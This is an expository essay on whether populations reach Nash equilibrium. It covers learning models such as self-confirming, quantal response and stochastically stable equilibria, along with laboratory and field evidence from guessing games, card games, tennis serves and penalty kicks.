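Sun and Guo prove that when payoffs change linearly with the population shares, as they do when people meet in random pairs, the state-robust equilibria of almost every game are exactly its strict pure equilibria. A mixed equilibrium can be state-robust only if its strategies earn the same as each other at every state, not merely at the equilibrium, as two interchangeable ways of complying with a regulation might.

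The test suits a forecaster who publishes the shares and wants people to be right to act on them. It is much less informative about where a population will settle, and Sun and Guo do not present it as a test of stability. At 41% hawks, Dove has the higher payoff, so the prediction fails, but some hawks then become doves and the share returns to 40%. The half-and-half coordination mix also fails the test, but there the deviation grows. If 51% use the first strategy, it has the higher payoff, and still more people adopt it. The test treats the two mixes alike, although only the hawk-dove mix is evolutionarily stable.

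It also counts any loss, however small, as a failure. The hawks who stay hawks at 41% lose 0.05 each, which is well within the "approximate equilibrium" Nash expected.

In two-population Hawk–Dove, the state-robustness test and the usual adjustment rules both select the two pure equilibria. They can disagree in the inspection game. If 41% of firms inspect instead of 40%, a workforce in which 20% shirk is no longer making a best reply, so the game has no state-robust equilibrium. Yet when workers and firms switch to best replies, their shares spiral in to 20% shirking and 40% inspecting.

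## Mistakes, noise and untried strategies

The city's shares reach 20% shirking and 40% inspection under best-reply adjustment because every worker knows what both strategies currently earn. Nash's learning premise assumes the same knowledge. But people who learn from experience find out only the results of strategies they have tried, so a worker who has never shirked has no experience of what shirking earns.

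### Beliefs that nobody tests

Suppose that workers see only their own pay. A worker who shirks finds out whether an inspector came, because she either keeps the wage or loses it. A worker who works gets 6 in either case and learns nothing about inspections. Suppose also that every worker believes half the firms inspect. Then all of them work, and the firms, which receive full output every day, all trust them. The belief is badly wrong, since no firm inspects and anyone who shirked would earn 10, but nobody sees evidence against it because nobody shirks.

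*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) gave patterns like this their name. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's beliefs, which are correct about everything that play reveals but may be wrong about the rest. Nash equilibrium requires beliefs about the rest to be correct too, and in the city they are not.

Whether self-confirming equilibria can differ from Nash equilibria depends partly on what players see. The original definition assumes that everyone sees how each play of the game ended. A worker would then know every evening whether an inspector had come, and in a game where both sides move at once, the only self-confirming equilibria would be Nash equilibria. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine 2009) also discusses situations in which players see less, such as a sealed-bid auction that reveals only the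 winner and the winning bid. Players in the city also see less than the original definition assumes.

The workers need not all believe the same thing. Suppose 20% of them shirk every day and know the inspection rate exactly, while the other 80% have always worked because they fear inspections. At 20% shirking the firms are indifferent, so let 10% of them inspect. Shirkers then average 9 and everyone else gets 6, and neither group sees a reason to change. With 20% shirking, this holds at any inspection rate up to 40%. It also holds if fewer than 20% shirk and no firm inspects. If all workers had to share one belief, those who work would have to believe what the shirkers have discovered, and the only remaining outcomes would be the Nash equilibrium and the city where everybody works. The version with differing beliefs best suits Nash's argument, since his participants are thousands of people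 with separate histories, but it also strays furthest from his conclusion.

With three players, the problem can arise even if everyone sees how each play ends. Fudenberg and Levine give an abstract game that can be retold with two business partners, who each earn 1 while they stay together. Either can end the partnership, and an arbitrator who doesn't know which of them ended it then awards 3 to one and nothing to the other. Both stay because each expects the arbitrator to favor the other. They can't both be right, because if the arbitrator favors the first partner with probability *p*, leaving is worth 3*p* to the first and 3 × (1 − *p*) to the second, and one of these is at least 1.5, more than the 1 from staying. But they never go to arbitration, so they never find out.

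Knowing the arbitrator's preferences may or may not help. If both partners know that the arbitrator likes to favor the first partner, that partner leaves. If the arbitrator wants to punish whoever left, the award depends on the arbitrator's guess about who that was, and the partners can still disagree about that guess.

Fudenberg and Vespa (2019), in *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, tested the idea on 604 students. In each of 120 rounds, a sender of type Red or Blue chose In or Out. If the sender chose In, a receiver who didn't know the sender's type chose one of two responses. Red senders always did better with In, but Blue senders did better with In only if receivers gave the favorable response more than 10 times in 13. Receivers preferred that response as long as more than a third of the senders they faced were Red, so in the only Nash equilibrium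 both types of sender choose In.

When types changed at random from round to round, senders learned from their Red rounds how receivers responded, and nearly 70% settled on In when they were Blue. When each sender kept one type throughout, about half the Blue senders settled on Out. Almost all of these had gathered very little information, though by the end receivers were giving the favorable response more than 95% of the time. The gap of about 20 percentage points is good evidence that untested beliefs can keep people out of equilibrium. Such beliefs don't explain every case, since some 30% stayed out even when their Red rounds had shown them how receivers behaved. Fudenberg and Vespa think risk aversion may account for some of these.

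### How much experimentation is enough

Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, argues that no reasonable model of social learning should settle outside equilibrium, because someone could then do better and, in a stable environment, should eventually notice. He adds that this assumes the person could have thought of the better strategy and that it is worth trying.

Suppose a worker thinks there is a one-in-four chance that only 10% of firms inspect and a three-in-four chance that 60% do. She expects 5.25 from a day of shirking, which is 0.75 less than the 6 she gets from working. She puts the chance of getting away with it at 52.5%. If she does, she raises her probability that only 10% of firms inspect to about 43%, and now expects 6.14 a day from shirking. If she is caught, she goes back to work. Averaged over both outcomes, trying it once raises her expected payoff by 0.075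 for each later day. She needs ten later days to make up the 0.75, so the trial isn't worthwhile if she is leaving town tomorrow.

Fudenberg and Levine report that, in general, players who are patient enough and play for long enough experiment enough to rule out outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria. Mistaken beliefs about what happens two steps away from ordinary play are harder to remove and can survive. Suppose everybody tries something unusual on day *t* with probability 1/*t*. A player who moves every day never stops experimenting, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But a player who moves only after somebody else's experiment will experiment on day *t* with probability 1/*t*², since both must experiment on the same day, and those probabilities add up to only about 1.6. So the partners would go on testing the arbitrator, but someone whose turn comes only after an arbitration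 might try an alternative once or twice and then never again.

People can also gather plenty of evidence and summarize it too coarsely. Suppose firms inspect every Monday and Tuesday and never on other days, and 20% of workers shirk each day, which leaves the firms indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. A worker who remembers only that inspectors come 40% of the time is indifferent between working and shirking, although she could average 8.4 by working on Mondays and Tuesdays and shirking on other days. Philippe Jehiel's *analogy-based expectation equilibrium* covers cases like this, in which players lump different situations together and are right only about the average. Fudenberg and Levine complain that the concept rules out little unless one specifies which situations people lump together.

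### Trying everything once

The opposite case is a player who tries every strategy, but not often enough. In *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1998) imagine newcomers who try each strategy once and then keep whichever did best. Newcomers need to know only which strategies are available. The population is in equilibrium when they choose strategies in the same proportions as the existing players, so the proportions don't change. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

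Working always pays a worker 6. A trial of shirking pays 10 if the firm trusts and 0 if it inspects, so a new worker becomes a shirker exactly when her trial meets a trusting firm. The share of shirkers must therefore equal the share of trusting firms. A firm's trial of trusting pays 10 if the worker works and −10 if she shirks, and its trial of inspecting pays 8 or −2. It becomes an inspector exactly when its trial of trusting meets a shirker, so the share of inspectors must equal the share of shirkers. Both conditions hold only when half the workers shirk and half the firms inspect. Workers and firms who copied anyone who had earned more also settled at this point, which is not a Nash equilibrium.

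Players like these may even use strictly dominated strategies, which no rational player would choose. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people own two books each. Each values their own books at 1 apiece and the other's at 3, and decides how many to give away without any promise of a return. Giving nothing is better whatever the other person does. Yet in one equilibrium 52% give nothing, 28% give one book and 20% give both, because people who tried giving when they happened to meet a generous partner credit the result to their own gift. Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, modelled the story about newcomers as an explicit process of change and found that stable equilibria can also include strictly dominated strategies.

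As players try each strategy more times, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria. In the earlier example, with the inspection rate fixed at 40%, at least 38% of workers shirked when they chose after ten trials of each strategy. If firms also choose on the basis of ten trials, the equilibrium has about 23% shirking and 52% inspecting.

### Better choices more often

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, put the imperfection in the choice and leave beliefs correct. Their players choose better strategies more often than worse ones, but not always, and they expect the same of others. In the most common version, the logit, the probability of shirking is

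1 / (1 + *e*^(−λ × *d*)),

where *d* is how much more shirking pays than working and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At λ = 2, someone who would lose 1 by choosing wrongly does so about 12% of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium, the probabilities that players respond to are the ones their responses produce. If *x* is the share of workers who shirk and *y* the share of firms that inspect, then

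*x* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−λ(4 − 10*y*))) and *y* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−λ(10*x* − 2))).

The table gives the solutions, together with those for players who sample.

| | Workers who shirk | Firms that inspect |
|---|---|---|
| One trial of each strategy | 50% | 50% |
| Ten trials | 23% | 52% |
| A hundred trials | 19% | 44% |
| Logit, λ = 0.2 | 40% | 60% |
| Logit, λ = 1 | 21% | 53% |
| Logit, λ = 2 | 19% | 47% |
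| Logit, λ = 10 | 20% | 41% |
| Nash equilibrium | 20% | 40% |

Nash expected equilibrium to be only approximate, and the table shows how close the approximation is. Shirking comes close to 20% fairly soon, but inspections stay too high for much longer, and the errors don't cancel out across thousands of people. If exactly 40% of firms inspected, working and shirking would give a worker the same payoff, and people who choose noisily would split about evenly between them. Shirking can fall to around 20% only if it is clearly the worse choice, which takes more inspections. In the city of ten trials, a shirker averages 4.8 and a colleague who works gets 6.

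Noise also removes an odd feature of the mixed equilibrium, which is that firms don't inspect less when inspections become more expensive. In Nash's version, doubling the cost of an inspection from 2 to 4 doubles shirking and leaves the inspection rate unchanged. With noise at λ = 1, the same increase raises shirking from 21% to 38% and lowers inspections from 53% to 45%.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without further assumptions about the errors, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game in strategic form. This is possible because the errors can be distributed differently for different strategies. Suppose a worker nearly always overestimates the payoff from shirking by 2 and very occasionally underestimates it by an enormous amount. Her errors average zero, but she will usually shirk even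 when it pays 1 less than working.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, reply that applied work almost always assumes errors that are independent and follow the same distribution for every strategy. Under this assumption, people choose the better of two strategies more than half the time, whatever the distribution. In the inspection game, shirking must then be below 50%. Either it is above 20% and most firms inspect, or it is below 20% and between 40% and 50% of firms inspect. Those combinations make up about a sixth of all possible ones, so data could easily contradict the theory. The reply works as long as researchers keep to the assumption.

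### Mistakes that choose an equilibrium

In a game with several equilibria, mistakes can move a population from one to another. The usual example comes from Rousseau. Two hunters who both hunt stag get 4 each, a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts hare always gets 3. All-stag and all-hare are both strict equilibria. Everyone prefers all-stag, but hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to do the same.

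Suppose 100 people meet in random pairs every day. Each plays a best reply to the previous day's shares of stag and hare hunters, apart from occasional mistakes. If everyone hunts stag, about 25 mistakes on the same day push the share hunting stag below 75%, so the rest switch to hare. If everyone hunts hare, about 75 mistakes on the same day are needed to make stag worthwhile. If each person independently makes a mistake one time in ten, 25 or more mistakes in a day are rare, but 75 or more are over 10⁴⁷ times rarer. Over a long enough period, the population therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare.

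Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, proved the general result for symmetric games with two strategies and two strict equilibria in which everyone does the same thing. As mistakes become rare, the population spends nearly all its time in the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, the one whose strategy does better against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy. Here the average payoff against such an opponent is 3 for hare and 2 for stag. Theorists call a state *stochastically stable* if the share of time the population spends in it doesn't shrink to zero as mistakes become rare. Peyton Young published a similar analysis in the same year. The logit equilibrium also favors hare in this game, since the share who hunt stag falls from a half toward zero if λ rises gradually from 0.

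Mistakes therefore supply the unique prediction that Nash's rational players needed but could not deduce. Hunters choosing together would pick a different equilibrium. In Mailath's version, a team's output depends on whichever worker makes the least effort, and there too the high-effort equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff but is riskier.

### Waiting for the long run

The prediction may take a very long time to come true. If each hunter has a 10% chance of error, 25 of 100 hunters will make a mistake on the same day about once in 210 years of daily hunting. At 1%, the wait is more than 10²⁴ years, far longer than the age of the universe. The theorem describes what happens as the error rate goes to zero, where the wait is longest. The wait is also longer in larger populations, because the required share of mistakes stays the same while the actual share varies less from day to day. A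 large group that starts with stag will therefore go on hunting stag for any period that matters to its members, and its history is a better guide to its behavior than risk dominance is.

The wait is much shorter if people deal only with their neighbors. Suppose the hunters form a ring, and each is paired every day with the person on the left or right at random. A stag hunter with one neighbor who hunts hare now averages 2 and switches to hare. Two adjacent mistakes are enough to start a run of hare hunters that grows by one person at each end every day and covers the ring in about seven weeks. With a 1% chance of error, two adjacent mistakes occur within a few months on average. A run of stag hunters among hare hunters shrinks from both ends, so stag hunting can't spread in the same way.

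The other difficulty concerns what a mistake is. The count of 25 against 75 determines the long-run outcome only if mistakes are about equally likely in both states. But hunters who live on hare may be less content than hunters who live on stag, and so more inclined to try something else. Suppose hare hunters err one time in ten and stag hunters one time in 10,000. Then 75 mistakes among hare hunters are far more likely than 25 among stag hunters, and stag prevails in the long run. More generally, if the error rate can shrink faster in one state than in the other, either equilibrium can prevail, depending on the rates chosen.

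Errors that become rarer as the loss from them grows have the opposite effect. Someone who wrongly hunts hare among stag hunters loses 1, while someone who wrongly hunts stag among hare hunters loses 3. Under the logit rule the second mistake is much rarer, so hare's advantage grows. Imitation changes the result again. Fudenberg and Levine describe a model by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson in which people whose payoffs disappoint them copy somebody at random. The risk-dominant equilibrium need not prevail in this model, because the strength of the pull toward each equilibrium matters as well as the number of mistakes needed to escape it.

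## Experiments on repeated and one-shot play

Experimenters began testing equilibrium almost as soon as Nash had defined it. In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation had two people play the game below 100 times in a row, with payoffs in pennies. Albert Tucker, Nash's supervisor, later made up the story about two suspects that gave the game its name, the Prisoner's Dilemma.

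| | Column's first option | Column's second option |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's first option** | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
| **Row's second option** | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

Row does better with the second option whatever Column does, and Column does better with the first. If they choose these options in every round, as equilibrium requires, Row earns nothing and Column earns 50 cents. If Row always chose the first option and Column the second, Row would earn 50 cents and Column a dollar. Roth (1993) reports in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that, in the pair whose play Flood described in detail, Row earned 40 cents and Column 65. Dresher and Flood concluded that people don't tend to choose equilibrium strategies, and that a principle of splitting the difference better describes how they play games of this kind.

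Nash disagreed, and they printed his comment. He wrote that the experiment had the two people play "one large multimove game", in which a strategy can include reactions to what the other player has done. For example, each could cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good. Against someone who follows that strategy, Row can gain at most half a cent by deviating, and Column at most a cent, in each case by defecting in the last round. So cooperation through nearly all of the 100 rounds is very close to an equilibrium of the long game. Nash was surprised by how badly the pair managed it, and wrote, "One would have thought them more rational."

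Nash proposed rotating the opponents and telling players nothing about one another's choices until the end. Rotation reproduces the assumption in his thesis that participants are drawn at random. Withholding information suits a test of the rationalistic account, because players who learn nothing between rounds face a new one-shot game each time. But it would ruin a test of the mass-action account, whose participants have to find out what their strategies earn. It does no harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the better option doesn't depend on the opponent. The two accounts therefore need different evidence. First choices, made without feedback, show how far reasoning takes people. To see what experience adds, experimenters have to rematch people anonymously over many rounds and let them see the results.

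In 1954, after a small experiment, Nash and three co-authors repeated half of this advice, that the same players should not play together repeatedly. Many later experimenters kept fixed pairs anyway, particularly in games with mixed equilibria. Most of those games are zero-sum, and Nash had excluded zero-sum games from his complaint because players in them have nothing to gain by cooperating.

### First encounters

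The guessing contest that Osborne and Rubinstein cite tests reasoning well because each step of elimination is easy and the steps lead to a single outcome. In Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), 15 to 18 students in a classroom each named a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won 20 marks (about $13). Nobody should name more than 67, because the average can't exceed 100. If everybody knows that, nobody should name more than 44, and so on down to 0, the only equilibrium.

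Nagel ran four such groups, with 67 people in all, and three groups, with 48 people in all, in which the target was half the average. Nobody in either set chose 0 in the first round, and only 6% chose a number below 10. The choices clustered around the numbers people reach if they start from 50 and multiply by the target fraction once or twice, which gives 33 and 22 for two thirds. Between 6% and 10% multiplied three or more times.

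These results are strong evidence against common knowledge of rationality but much weaker evidence against rationality itself. Only 10% of the players aiming at two thirds of the average named a number above 67, and those are the only numbers that one round of elimination rules out. The best choice, given what the others did, was about 25, so a student who worked out the equilibrium and named 0 would have lost to people who stopped after two steps.

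In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had students play a game once, then changed a payoff that should make no difference to equilibrium behavior. In one game, Column gets 80 for choosing differently from Row and 40 for matching. Row gets 80 for matching and 40 otherwise, except that the payoff for matching on the first option varies. Row's equilibrium odds must keep Column indifferent between the two options, and since Column's payoffs never change, neither do those odds.

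| Row's payoff for matching on the first option | Row chooses the first option: equilibrium | Row: observed | Column chooses the first option: equilibrium | Column: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The equilibrium prediction is accurate in the middle row of the table, where it coincides with a coin toss. In the other two rows, the Row players chose the option with the higher payoff. The Column players came much closer to their equilibrium odds, probably because they guessed what Row would do and responded to it. Oddly, a change in Row's own payoffs does not change Row's equilibrium odds, and the same is true of the inspector in the inspection game when the cost of an inspection rises.

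Goeree and Holt's other well-known case is the traveler's dilemma. Two people each claim between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the higher claimant also pays the lower one a penalty. It always pays to undercut the other slightly, so repeated elimination leaves only a claim of 180, whether the penalty is 180 cents or 5. Close to 80% of the students claimed the minimum when the penalty was 180, and about the same proportion claimed the maximum when it was 5. With the smaller penalty, a student who claims 300 against another 300 gives up only 4 cents by not claiming 299.

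Goeree and Holt looked for games in which the theory would fail, and paired each one with a version in which it works. Their results therefore show that equilibrium can fail badly, but not how often it does. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) largely avoid this problem by using 2,416 computer-generated games, each with two strategies per player and at least one equilibrium in pure strategies. They recruited 4,900 people online and gave each person 20 of the games, changing the opponent every time and reporting no results in between, much as Nash had recommended.

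Zhu and colleagues scored each theory on a scale from the accuracy of random guessing (0%) to that of a neural network trained on the same 93,460 choices (100%). Nash equilibrium scores 24%, and a model with "level-1" players scores 82%. Level-1 players assume that their opponent chooses at random, and respond with some noise and risk aversion. In the inspection game, a level-1 worker works and a level-1 firm inspects, and neither needs to consider the other's payoffs. The comparison favors the level-1 model a little, because Zhu and colleagues fitted its noise and risk aversion to the data, while plain Nash equilibrium has no parameters to fit, so not all of the 58-point gap comes from shallow reasoning.

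The fit rises to 96% in a model where everyone reasons two levels deep but the noise varies from game to game. People choose well in some games and almost at random in others, and one thing that makes a game hard is the number of reasoning steps its equilibrium requires. In a follow-up with 500 new games, people took longer over the harder ones and were less confident in their choices. These results are awkward for the rationalistic account, which is most needed in unfamiliar and complicated games, where players have no relevant experience to draw on.

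### What experience changes

Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the chosen numbers and their average after each one. The table gives the median choice, averaged over the groups.

| Round | Target: two thirds of the average | Target: half the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 20 |
| 2 | 21 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |

Choices moved steadily toward the equilibrium because players reasoned from a lower average each round, not because they learned to reason further. Nagel measured their depth of reasoning by counting steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50. If players had been learning to reason further, they should have gone from two steps to three, then four. But in the groups aiming at two thirds of the average, two steps was the most common depth in every later round (31%, 46% and 48% of choices), and never more than 8% of choices went beyond three. Nagel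 found that a simpler rule fits better. Players who had aimed too high relative to the last average aimed lower next time, and players who had aimed too low aimed higher. About 73% of the changes went in the direction this rule predicts.

In three further groups, the target was four thirds of the average. That game has two equilibria that matter, 0 and 100, and eliminating dominated strategies rules out nothing. Players still moved toward an equilibrium, with 16% choosing 100 in round two and 68% by round four. They moved toward 100 rather than 0 because the first round's average was around 60, so the history of play determined which equilibrium they approached.

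The experiment doesn't quite match what Nash had in mind, since the same people stayed together for all four rounds. Some players in the four-thirds groups wrote that they had tried to pull the average back down. Four rounds is also a small number. But in a group of 15 or more, one person has little influence on the average, and the difference between the first and fourth rounds is large.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning is less fixed than Nagel's count implies. Gill and Prowse found that in repeated guessing games, people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability reasoned at higher levels and adjusted to the ability of their opponents, while the less able didn't adjust at all. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Strategies, beliefs, and cognitive ability*, classified many players of an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as level-1 or level-2, and found that both ability and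 experience predicted the higher level. So some people may learn from experience to think harder about their opponents, as well as learning which choices earn more.

Experience doesn't always teach people to play the equilibrium. In 1999 Monica Capra, Goeree, Holt and a colleague ran a version of the traveler's dilemma, with claims from 80 to 200 cents, over ten rounds with random rematching and feedback, which is close to what a test of mass action requires. With a penalty of 50 or 80 cents, claims settled near the minimum, as equilibrium predicts. With a penalty of 5 or 10, they stayed near the maximum. Once most people claim close to 200, someone who claims 80 earns only about 85, so players correctly learn that the equilibrium strategy is a bad one. They could have earned slightly more by undercutting the others by a few cents, but they didn't.

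Nash's final premise, that people use only the strategies that earn the most, fails here. If people tolerate small losses, play in the inspection game stays somewhere near the equilibrium, but play in the traveler's dilemma can stay at the opposite end of the range of possible claims. Quantal response equilibrium, in which people are less likely to make a mistake the more it reduces their payoff, predicts this pattern. Holt and Roth wrote in 2004 that experiments had found many games in which play quickly converges to equilibrium and many in which equilibrium remains a poor predictor, which still seems a fair description.

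### Averages and individuals

The two accounts make different predictions about mixed equilibria. The mass-action account predicts how often each strategy is played in the population and that the strategies in use earn the same on average, but it does not predict how any one person's choices vary from day to day. The city's 2,000 permanent shirkers are part of an equilibrium, although each of them is predictable. If each player deliberately randomizes instead, a player's choices should also be independent of their earlier ones.

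In Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment, which became the standard test, 25 fixed pairs of students played a card game 105 times. Each player chose an ace, two, three or joker. The first player won if both showed jokers or if they showed two different number cards, and otherwise the second player won. Each round had only two possible results, so attitudes to risk can't affect the prediction. In equilibrium, both players use the joker 40% of the time and each other card 20%, and the first player wins 40% of the rounds.

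The first players won 41% of the time. They showed the joker 36% of the time, and their opponents showed it 43% of the time. Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalyzed the data in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* and found much less support for the theory than these averages suggest. (In two-person zero-sum games, "minimax" play is the same as equilibrium play.) The students' choices depended on their own earlier choices, and several students also responded to their opponents' past moves. Brown and Rosenthal took this as a sign that the players didn't believe they were facing equilibrium opponents. Play did not move closer to equilibrium as the students gained experience.

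Even the averages support the theory less than they appear to. Against opponents who play the joker 43% of the time, a joker wins 43% of rounds and a number card wins 38% on average. The first players should therefore have played the joker more often than the theory predicts, but they played it less often.

The dependence between rounds counts against deliberate randomizing but not against mass action, which doesn't require independence. The missing trend toward equilibrium is more of a problem for mass action, though a student who faces one opponent for 105 rounds learns about that opponent's habits and not about a population. Shachat (2002), in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, tested whether people depart from equilibrium because they can't produce random sequences. He had players of O'Neill's game state their mixed strategies directly, and their choices still didn't match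 the equilibrium. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx (2001), in *Does Minimax Work?*, did find experimental support for the theory in two-person zero-sum games. Binmore has long held that game theory should be expected to work in a laboratory only if the problem is simple, the incentives are adequate and people have enough time for trial and error. The mass-action interpretation relies on similar conditions, and a student's first hour with an unfamiliar card game may well not meet them.

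### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Professional athletes have had the time and the incentive to learn equilibrium play. Walker and Wooders's *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* treats each point in tennis as a game in which the server aims left or right and the receiver chooses which way to lean. In equilibrium, the server must win equally often whether serving left or right. In about 3,000 serves from ten championship matches, the win rates fit the theory, but the players switched direction too often for their choices to be independent.

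Ten matches give a weak test, since moderate differences in win rates could go undetected. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2016), in *Nash at Wimbledon*, therefore used ball-tracking data on nearly 500,000 serves in 3,172 matches. Their statistical test has a random element, so they ran it many times and counted how often it rejected equal win rates at the 5% level. It never rejected them for men's first serves. For women, it rejected them in 44.9% of runs on first serves and 16.0% on second serves. When the receiver ranked in the top half, however, the women's data were also consistent with equal win rates. The same test rejected equality every time on O'Neill's 5,250 decisions. The published version, *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (2023), again reports a remarkably close fit for men.

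Gauriot and his co-authors suspect that men and women differ because of the importance of the serve. Men's first serves average 160 kilometers an hour and women's 135, and a man who returns serve badly is at a greater disadvantage, so fewer such men stay at the top. This explanation relies on selection and practice, and doesn't assume that anybody calculates. Both sexes still switch serve direction more often than they would at random, though higher-ranked men do so less. This doesn't rule out equilibrium, because a receiver may find it easier to return a serve that lands where the last one did, in which case good servers should switch more often than random play would.

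In the latest large study, *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) find evidence against equilibrium play. They include serves aimed at the receiver's body as well as those aimed left and right, and look at the chance of winning the whole service game instead of single points. They reject the hypothesis that all serve strategies do equally well, and calculate that most elite servers could win significantly more often by choosing their directions better. The calculation takes the receivers' current behavior as given, and receivers would presumably adapt, so the gains might not last. But in equilibrium, no server could gain by changing strategy while the receivers' behavior stayed the same. Equal win rates between left and right now look like weaker evidence of equilibrium than they did, and tennis no longer clearly supports the claim that experts play equilibrium.

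Penalty kicks in soccer resemble Nash's populations more closely, because a kicker rarely meets the same goalkeeper twice, but this also makes them hard to study. Gauriot and colleagues describe two well-known attempts. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) collected all 459 penalties from three years of the French and Italian leagues and confirmed several qualitative predictions, for instance that kickers aim for the center more often than goalkeepers stay there. They rejected equal success rates at the 10% level for five of the 27 kickers with at least five kicks, when chance alone would produce about three rejections. Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied 22 kickers with at least 30 penalties each and rejected equal success rates on the left and right for only two at the 5% level. The objection to both studies is that the right odds depend on the goalkeeper, and that a few dozen kicks are too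 few to reveal small differences.

Sentana's *Testing mixed strategies in the field* (2025) avoided the first problem by having the same pairs of junior players face each other repeatedly on the field. Their play was consistent with mixed equilibrium, though the least experienced goalkeepers seem to have partly departed from it. So players don't have to be professionals to play this way, but some experience with the game appears to help.

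Perfectly rational players would apply the same reasoning to any game, while players who have learned from experience should be good at the games they know. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that professional soccer players also play equilibrium in abstract card games in the laboratory. Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, could not reproduce this with professionals, and Wooders argued in 2010 that Palacios-Huerta and Volij's own data contradict the theory. The skeptics seem more likely to be right, which would mean that the athletes' skill is specific to their sport.

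### Whole populations

All of these studies look at individuals or pairs, but a few laboratory experiments have come closer to Nash's populations. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) had people play Hawk–Dove on computers in continuous time, in 120-second periods, with earnings accumulating moment by moment depending on what the others were doing. When everyone belonged to one population, the share of hawks converged closely to the mixed equilibrium. When the same people played in two separate populations, one side moved toward Hawk and the other toward Dove.

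This is about the clearest evidence for the mass-action account, because both treatments used the same payoff table. The mixed equilibrium exists in both, and someone reasoning from the table alone has no reason to expect it in one treatment and a pure equilibrium in the other. The theory of population adjustment predicts this difference. The two-population groups moved toward the pure equilibrium, but not all of them reached it. Continuous play also gives people much faster and better information than a worker gets from a day of shirking.

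Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014) used similar software for rock-paper-scissors, a game in which theory predicts cycles. Eight people each played against the whole group at once, while a colored map on the screen showed which choices were currently profitable. When the software made them change their mixtures slowly, the group's play moved in clear cycles, with the size and direction that standard learning models predict. When they could change instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. In control sessions with separate rounds, the cycles were weak or absent, so the effect depends partly on the technology.

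Cycles can appear in ordinary rounds too. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) cites experiments in which people repeat a move after a win and change it after a loss, so that their choices cycle instead of being random. In one, by Wang and colleagues (2014), 360 students in groups of six played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against randomly chosen members of their group. Overall they chose each move about equally often, as the equilibrium predicts, but the proportions within each group cycled slowly.

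Cason and his co-authors also found that the shares averaged over time came fairly close to equilibrium, even in groups that never settled. Many earlier experimenters reported such averages as support for Nash, but a population that is cycling can produce the same averages as one at rest. Where the cycles were large, the average over the cycle that best-reply adjustment would follow matched some features of the data that the equilibrium did not.

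## The dispute over which account is more credible

In many of these experiments, people move toward equilibrium with experience but seldom reach it by reasoning alone. This supports the view, which several game theorists had already reached, that bounded rationality gives the more credible reason to expect equilibrium. Nearly everyone notices which of their own choices have worked well, but few people reason more than two or three steps ahead, and they rarely know a stranger's payoffs and expectations, which the theorems about rational players require them to know.

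Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, named the two routes to equilibrium. Players reach it *eductively* if they deduce it by thinking about one another, and *evolutively* if it emerges from a long process of trial, imitation or selection, which can happen even if nobody understands the game. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, Binmore thought the eductive route has limits even for ideal reasoners. He imagined two players as Turing machines, idealized computers that can carry out any step-by-step calculation, and gave each a full description of the other. If each machine works out what the other will do before choosing a best reply, each calculation has to wait for the other, and neither ever finishes, however much computing power the machines have.

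Mailath makes the fullest case for learning. He argues that equilibrium requires players to maximize and to have correct expectations about one another. He considers four possible sources of correct expectations (talking before the game, a theory that everybody knows, focal points and learning) and concludes that learning is the "least problematic". Assuming that players know one another's conjectures, as Aumann and Brandenburger do, seems to him hardly better than assuming equilibrium. He also thinks that the limits on people's understanding matter more than the limits on their calculation. The chess champion Garry Kasparov knew the rules of chess and knew that he had not found a winning strategy, whereas most people in most situations do not know that they are playing a game. They can still copy what succeeds without knowing why. Mailath therefore sees equilibrium as the steady state of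 a community whose members are "myopically groping toward maximizing behavior".

### The comparison with profit maximization

Economists had used a similar argument about firms. Critics complained that real managers follow rules of thumb rather than maximize profit. Milton Friedman answered in 1953 that firms far from the maximum go out of business, so economists can treat the survivors as if they maximized. At the seminar recorded by Kuhn and colleagues, Jörgen Weibull said that Nash's mass-action argument was similar in spirit. Weibull's *The ‘as if’ Approach to Game Theory* (1994) extends the idea to games in general: biological or social selection may bring long-run behavior into line with the theory even if no player has the knowledge it assumes.

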